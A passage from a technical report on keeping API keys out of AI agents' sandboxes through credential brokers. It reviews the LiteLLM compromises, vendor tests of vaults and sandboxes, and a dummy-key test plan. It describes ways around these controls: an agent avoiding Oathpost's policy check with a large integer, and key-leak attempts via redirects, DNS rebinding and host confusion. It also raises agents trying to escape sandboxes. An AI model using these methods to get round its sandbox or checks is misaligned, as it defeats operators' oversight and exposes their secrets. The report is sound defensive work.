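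Attackers have exploited at least one flaw in LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42271. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of known exploited flaws on 8 June, according to the security company Brandefense. A fixed version is available.

Criminals also tampered with LiteLLM itself twice in one year. In March, a group called TeamPCP published malicious versions on PyPI, Python's public package registry. Unit 42 reports that the same campaign compromised the security scanners Trivy and KICS, and that the malware stole cloud tokens, SSH keys and Kubernetes secrets.

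The second attack, in October, began with a configuration file that LiteLLM's developers had accidentally published in May. The file contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The developers noticed and removed the file but didn't revoke the key, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Months later, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a token there that controlled all of LiteLLM's GitHub repositories.

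The attacker then released a malicious version, 1.107.0, which stayed on PyPI for about two hours. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, though a single organisation's automated builds can account for many of those. The malware ran whenever Python started on the machine, even if the program did not use LiteLLM. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which models they gave access to. No organisation has publicly confirmed a breach.

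What this attack could steal depended on where LiteLLM 1.107.0 was running. If an agent installed it in a sandbox while fixing a test, the malware could steal a key forwarded into the sandbox, but not one held by a broker on the host. If the broker was running that version, the malware was on the same machine as every key the broker held.

Broker operators should therefore pin the version they run and wait before installing a new one, unless it fixes a serious flaw. The broker also needs its own egress allowlist. It normally has to reach only a few model providers, so the host can block its other outbound connections, which makes stolen keys harder to send out. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* recommends limiting gateways' outbound traffic and alerting staff when a process tries to read credentials from memory.

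### Is one guarded store safer than many copies?

The usual answer to concerns about keeping keys in one place is that one store is easier to patch and monitor than many copies, and its keys are easier to rotate. Thieves do find the copies, as *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, September 2026) shows. It describes decoy machines holding fake Amazon credentials. One attacker took 53 credentials in six days and tried to use them on Bedrock within ten seconds of each theft. The attacker's script looked for files such as `.env.anthropic` and `.claude.json`, where developers and coding agents leave keys.

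Scattered copies also tend to stay valid, because an owner who has lost track of a copy is unlikely to replace the key. Truffle Security found more than 9,000 pairs of publicly accessible Amazon keys that still worked (Muncaster, 2026, *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys*).

As a rough calculation, suppose 40 sandboxes each hold a copy of the same key, and each has a 1% chance of having it stolen in a given month. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one copy is stolen that month is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. Keeping the key only in a broker is safer as long as the broker's own chance of losing it is lower than that, which is an easy standard to meet.

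The broker must be more secure if it holds more keys. Suppose the same 40 sandboxes use ten keys, with each key in four sandboxes. Each key then has about a 3.9% chance of being stolen in a month (1 − 0.99⁴). A thief who breaks into the broker gets all ten keys, so the broker loses fewer keys on average only if its monthly risk of a break-in is below 3.9%. If one infected package were likely to hit all the sandboxes at once, that threshold would fall to 1%.

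These percentages are invented, but most private brokers with an attentive owner should meet even the lowest threshold. A gateway on the public internet that still uses its default master key almost certainly can't, given how persistently Amazon's attackers searched for such gateways. Operators can also limit the damage from a single break-in by running a separate broker for each team and putting a spending cap on every key the broker holds.

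How easy patching is depends on how many brokers there are. METR can upgrade Middleman once for everyone, but Docker Sandboxes runs a proxy on each developer's machine, so a company with 200 developers had to install version 0.55.0 up to 200 times. Rotation is easier only if the broker has the only copy of the key. If someone has pasted the key into a script, replacing it breaks the script, so people have a reason to delay. LiteLLM's developers knew which key they had exposed in May, but it was still valid in October.

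## What have tests of these designs shown?

Published tests show that a broker can make authenticated calls while the key stays out of the sandbox. They give much less evidence about whether a determined attacker could obtain the key, because the products' makers ran most of the tests and mainly tried attacks they had already planned for.

The evidence is clearer for agents that run without a broker. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) examined 12 AI agents built to test computer systems for weaknesses. In 11 of them, an attacker who could run code where the agent's commands run could reach secrets such as model keys or stored logs. Many of the agents ran the harness and the commands in the same container, even though running the commands requires no secrets.

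### Corvic's 16 probes

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, researchers at Corvic AI test their company's own product, Corvic Security Vault. The vault is an injecting proxy. For each outside service, it keeps a record called a connector, which contains the service's address, the key and the header that should carry the key. Code in the sandbox receives only the connector's identifier.

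The researchers set out to test four properties:

- **Non-observability:** code in the sandbox can't read the key.
- **Origin binding:** the vault attaches the key only to requests for the connector's own address.
- **No ambient identity:** the sandbox has no cloud identity that could replace the vault's keys.
- **Central management:** the vault manages each connector's status and settings in one place, and shows them without showing the key.

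The researchers ran two experiments on 27 September 2026, one with a connector for FRED, a US economic data service, and one with a connector for GitHub. Each probe was a scripted check whose expected outcome they had fixed in advance. All 16 probes had the expected security outcome, but none seems to test central management.

| What the probes tried | What happened |
|---|---|
| Reading the environment | 20 variables, none with a suspicious name or a recognisable key |
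| Opening 12 common credential files | None existed |
| Inspecting a GitHub request before it left the program | No `Authorization` header |
| Calling GitHub | Succeeded, with the vault supplying the key |
| Calling echo services, which return the request they receive | No key in the replies |
| Calling OpenAI without an OpenAI connector | Refused for lack of authentication |
| Calling Amazon's and Google's metadata services | Timed out after six seconds |

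The successful GitHub call is a positive control. Without it, a vault that never added a key would pass every leak check. The calls to OpenAI and the echo services are negative controls, which would have shown if the vault attached its key to every request.

The FRED connector failed its positive control. FRED requires the key in the web address, but the connector put it in the `Authorization` header, so FRED returned a missing-key error. Nothing leaked, but the researchers conclude that storing keys centrally doesn't ensure that each one is set up correctly. The failure also weakens the FRED experiment as evidence, because a vault that added no key could have produced the same results. The GitHub experiment doesn't have this problem.

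Sixteen hand-picked probes can show that the basic mechanism worked for one connector on one day. A single key in an echo reply would also have disproved origin binding. The probes can't show how often the vault fails, because the researchers neither sampled them at random nor repeated them. Even if 16 randomly sampled probes had all passed, the result would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 17%, at 95% confidence. The researchers searched for keys using known key formats and telltale variable names, so they could have missed a key in an unfamiliar format.

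The researchers list several attacks they did not try, including redirects, DNS rebinding, capturing renewed login tokens and compromising the destination. A compromised destination matters because the vault sends it the real key by design. They also did not verify the vault's encryption, its separation of customers or the completeness of its logs. Docker Sandboxes would probably have passed similar probes while it had the kit flaw, because the proxy misdirected a key only after someone changed the kit.

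The paper also scores eight threats before and after adding the vault. Each score is a likelihood multiplied by an impact, both rated from 1 to 5.

| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Prompt injection through material the agent reads | 25 | 12 |
| Code sends a key to the wrong host | 20 | 4 |
| Code finds a key in the sandbox | 20 | 4 |
| A connector has too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
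| Someone reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Logs or errors reveal a secret | 16 | 8 |
| Someone misconfigures a connector | 9 | 6 |

Employees of the vault's maker assigned these scores by judgement, so the fall from 25 to 4 is not a measured sixfold drop in risk. The small improvement for connectors with too many permissions is still convincing, because a GitHub token that can delete a repository can do so whether the agent holds the token or the vault adds it.

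### Tracekit Box

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox with more extensive tests. Each job runs in a microVM with no network card, and the only way out is vsock, a direct channel between a virtual machine and its host. A separate program on the host, called the signer, allows or refuses each connection, each file change and each command that the host starts in the sandbox, and signs a record of every decision. If the signer stops responding, Tracekit Box refuses all further actions of these kinds.

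Tracekit Box uses an injecting proxy that replaces each key's placeholder with the real key only in one named header and only when the hostname matches exactly. In the traffic it decrypts, the proxy also blocks the placeholder anywhere else and removes the real key from responses.

The host handles all name lookups, with safeguards against metadata access and DNS rebinding. If the agent tries to reach a site that isn't on the allowlist, the connection waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it.

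In Tracekit Box, the agent works on a copy of the project that leaves out `.env` and other credential files. Its changes come back as a patch, and nothing is written to the real project until the signer has approved every file. Changes to files that could run code later, such as automated build instructions, also need explicit permission from the operator.

Ghosh reports a test run from 26 October 2026 in which all 13 end-to-end checks passed on real virtual machines. In one check, a program that could see only the placeholder sent it to a test server, which received the real secret. In another, the program put the placeholder in a different header and the proxy blocked the request. A separate test confirmed that Tracekit Box won't start without a signer. Four of the project's first 16 automated runs had failed, including the one just before the reported run. Ghosh attributes these failures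 to setting up the tests.

The project also used fuzzing, which feeds a program many unusual or malformed inputs. Fifteen fuzz tests found nine faults, six of them in the proxy, and Ghosh has fixed them all. The most serious broke origin binding. A program could open a connection to the right host and then send a request over it that named `evil.example`. The proxy added the real key and passed the request on. If the right host's front-end server had forwarded the request to the named site, the key would have gone there too, while the signed record listed only the right host. None of the 13 end-to-end checks covers this case.

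In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) describes a similar experience with Oathpost, which Shaw built to check an agent's actions against a policy. Oathpost can do this in four places, including a network proxy. Shaw's hand-written test cases found no disagreement between the four, but 1,360 computer-generated cases exposed a fault in one of them. An agent could avoid the policy check by including an integer of 2⁵³ or more in a request. If the operator had set the session to fail open, nothing stopped the action. Both projects suggest that a list of passed checks is weak evidence unless someone has also tried inputs the developers didn't think of.

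Ghosh says that nobody has yet put a capable agent in the sandbox and told it to get out, and that overhead has not been measured. The 13 checks took 28.5 seconds in total, but that includes downloading an image, starting the virtual machine and several deliberate waits.

Ghosh's comparison with other products is less reliable. As far as Ghosh knows, agent sandboxes such as microsandbox and OpenShell don't keep keys out of the sandbox while letting the agent use them, but both products document features that do this.

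### SideKernel, and how many developers use a sandbox

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) starts from a different problem, that developers find sandboxes inconvenient. The system runs Claude Code in a microVM on a Mac, and an injecting proxy normally keeps Claude's credentials out of the sandbox. If the first login happens inside the sandbox, however, untrusted code could briefly read the new credentials before SideKernel copies them to the Mac's keychain and deletes them from the sandbox.

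The proxy protects only Claude's credentials, and SideKernel has no store for other secrets. SideKernel automatically shares the current directory with the sandbox, so the sandbox could read a `.env` file there. A user can block all internet traffic except Claude's API, but can't allow a chosen list of other sites.

Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other sandboxes on 23 tests of features that users had said they wanted, such as sharing files and keeping installed packages. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three passed 12 each. The tests don't measure speed or resistance to attack. One checks for a secure place to store Claude's credentials, but none involves trying to steal them. Prasakis also developed SideKernel, which has had no formal security review.

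Prasakis's survey gives some idea of how many developers use a sandbox at all. Of 80 respondents, 68 used AI coding agents.

| Use of a sandbox | Respondents | Share of the 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Use one now | 26 | 38.2% |
| Stopped using one | 7 | 10.3% |
| Have never used one | 35 | 51.5% |

Prasakis recruited people through professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich, and online groups at Georgia Tech. A third of the agent users worked in security, so Prasakis thinks the true rate of sandbox use is probably well below 38%.

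The survey's wording, on the other hand, may understate current sandbox use. Seven of the 35 people who said they had "never" used a sandbox also said the one built into their coding agent was sufficient. If all seven were using it, the share of current users would rise to 33 of 68, or about 49%. But a built-in sandbox doesn't necessarily protect a key. Claude Code's, for example, lets commands read credential files by default.

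None of the survey's multiple-choice questions covered where people kept their model keys. Twelve of the 26 current users ran Docker Sandboxes, which has a credential proxy, but some of them may have pasted a real key into the sandbox. Of the 35 who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it and only four had found it too difficult. Better brokers won't help these developers unless they start using a sandbox or get one by default.

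### How the studies compare

| Design | Attacker assumed | What the study measured | Result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corvic Security Vault | Someone who controls the agent's instructions | 16 scripted probes from inside the sandbox | All 16 as expected, but one connector couldn't authenticate | Redirects, DNS rebinding and a compromised destination |
| Tracekit Box | Anything inside the virtual machine | 13 end-to-end checks and 15 fuzz tests | All 13 passed; fuzzing found nine faults, now fixed | No capable agent trying to escape |
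| SideKernel | An agent with full control of the sandbox | 23 tests of useful features | 19 passed, level with Docker Sandboxes | No attempt to steal a key |
| Oathpost | An agent misled by hidden instructions | Whether four checkpoints apply the same policy | One fault, which generated cases found | No test of how it handles keys |

The Tracekit Box tests are the most informative of these about brokers, mainly because they found faults. However, all four studies come from the systems' own makers, and it was an outside researcher who found Docker's kit flaw.

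Some stronger designs have no test results yet. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes giving each agent a separate key for each service. The key would never leave secure hardware, so untrusted code couldn't copy it. Ganesan hasn't built a full version. The design would still need a broker for any service that accepts only ordinary API keys.

### How much time does a broker add?

The available measurements suggest that a broker adds little delay compared with the time a model takes to answer. VMware's *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test, on VMware's own platform, of whether Envoy AI Gateway, an open-source gateway that can act as a relay, delays streamed answers. According to Tetrate's *Envoy AI Gateway Latency*, the gateway added about 2 milliseconds, or 0.01%, which implies that a typical request took about 20 seconds. Tetrate sells a product based on this gateway but didn't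 run the test.

Shaw measured a longer delay on one laptop, where the median policy decision took 54.7 milliseconds through the network proxy and 39.5 milliseconds inside the agent's own process. The difference suggests that the proxy adds roughly 15 milliseconds, but Shaw timed policy decisions, not the addition of a key. The 0.15 milliseconds that Jin and colleagues reported for CapSeal came from requests to local test servers.

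Over 200 consecutive model calls, a delay of 2 milliseconds per call adds 0.4 seconds and a delay of 15 milliseconds adds 3 seconds, while Inspect's bridge in Docker adds about 20 seconds. None of these figures isolates the time an injecting proxy takes to decrypt and re-encrypt traffic, so an operator who cares about speed would need to measure that directly.

### A test plan with a dummy key

An operator can run some of the missing tests with a dummy key, a random string that gives access to nothing. Chen and colleagues put a unique marker in each of their fake keys, which let them trace a leak to a particular skill and test run.

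The operator needs two web servers, called "right" and "wrong", that record every request they receive. The broker should attach the dummy key only to requests for the right server, and that server should accept only requests that carry the key. Both servers need public addresses and valid certificates, because a well-designed broker rejects private addresses and invalid certificates.

The real provider can't serve as the right server, because it would reject both the dummy key and the placeholder. If the broker can't use a custom host, the operator can run the second check below with a real key from a separate account that has a low spending cap.

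| Check | What to do | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Absent inside | Run a short agent task, then search the sandbox as root | No copy of the dummy key, plain or encoded |
| 2. Accepted at the right host | Send a normal request to the right server | The server receives the key once, in the expected header |
| 3. Withheld elsewhere | Try the misdirected requests listed below | The key reaches neither the wrong server nor the sandbox |
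| 4. Logged | Compare the broker's log with both servers' records | The log shows every attempt and never the key |
| 5. Revoked | End the run and repeat the normal request, then remove the key and try a new run | Both requests fail |

**Absent inside.** The search should cover process environments, files, logs and transcripts. It mustn't contain the key itself, or it will find its own copy. If the dummy key is `canary-7f3a`, these commands match it without containing it:

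```
grep -al 'canary-7f3[a]' /proc/[0-9]*/environ
grep -arl 'canary-7f3[a]' /home /root /tmp /workspace
```

The directories to search differ between sandboxes, and encoded copies of the key need their own patterns. Before relying on a search that finds no key, the operator should deliberately forward the dummy key into a disposable sandbox and confirm that the search finds it.

**Withheld elsewhere.** These attempts cover several of the attacks that Corvic's researchers left out, as well as faults found in other products:

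- Send the placeholder to the wrong server.
- Send it to the right server in the request body or an unexpected header.
- Send it to the right server over plain HTTP.
- Have the right server redirect the request to the wrong one.
- Open a connection to the right server, then name the wrong server in the request inside it.
- Point the right server's domain name at the wrong server's address.
- Have the right server return the key in its response, as a compromised destination might.
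- Change the destination in any kit or configuration file that a third party can edit, then start a new sandbox.

In the second and third attempts, the right server shouldn't receive the key either. The redirect and the returned key are the attempts most relevant to a relay.

The log should name the credential that the broker added, but Docker's log didn't. Checking requests also requires the servers' records, because a request can succeed and still be wrong. Shaw deliberately removed arguments from requests in 217 cases. In 97 of them the policy decision stayed the same, so only the recorded request revealed the fault.

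If the broker uses run tokens, the operator should check that they are revoked by copying one before the run ends and trying it afterwards, both from a sandbox and from another machine. A broker may also keep a cached key after someone removes it from storage, as Docker's can, so the operator should find out how long a removed key keeps working. All five checks are worth repeating after each upgrade, since Docker introduced its kit flaw in a new version.
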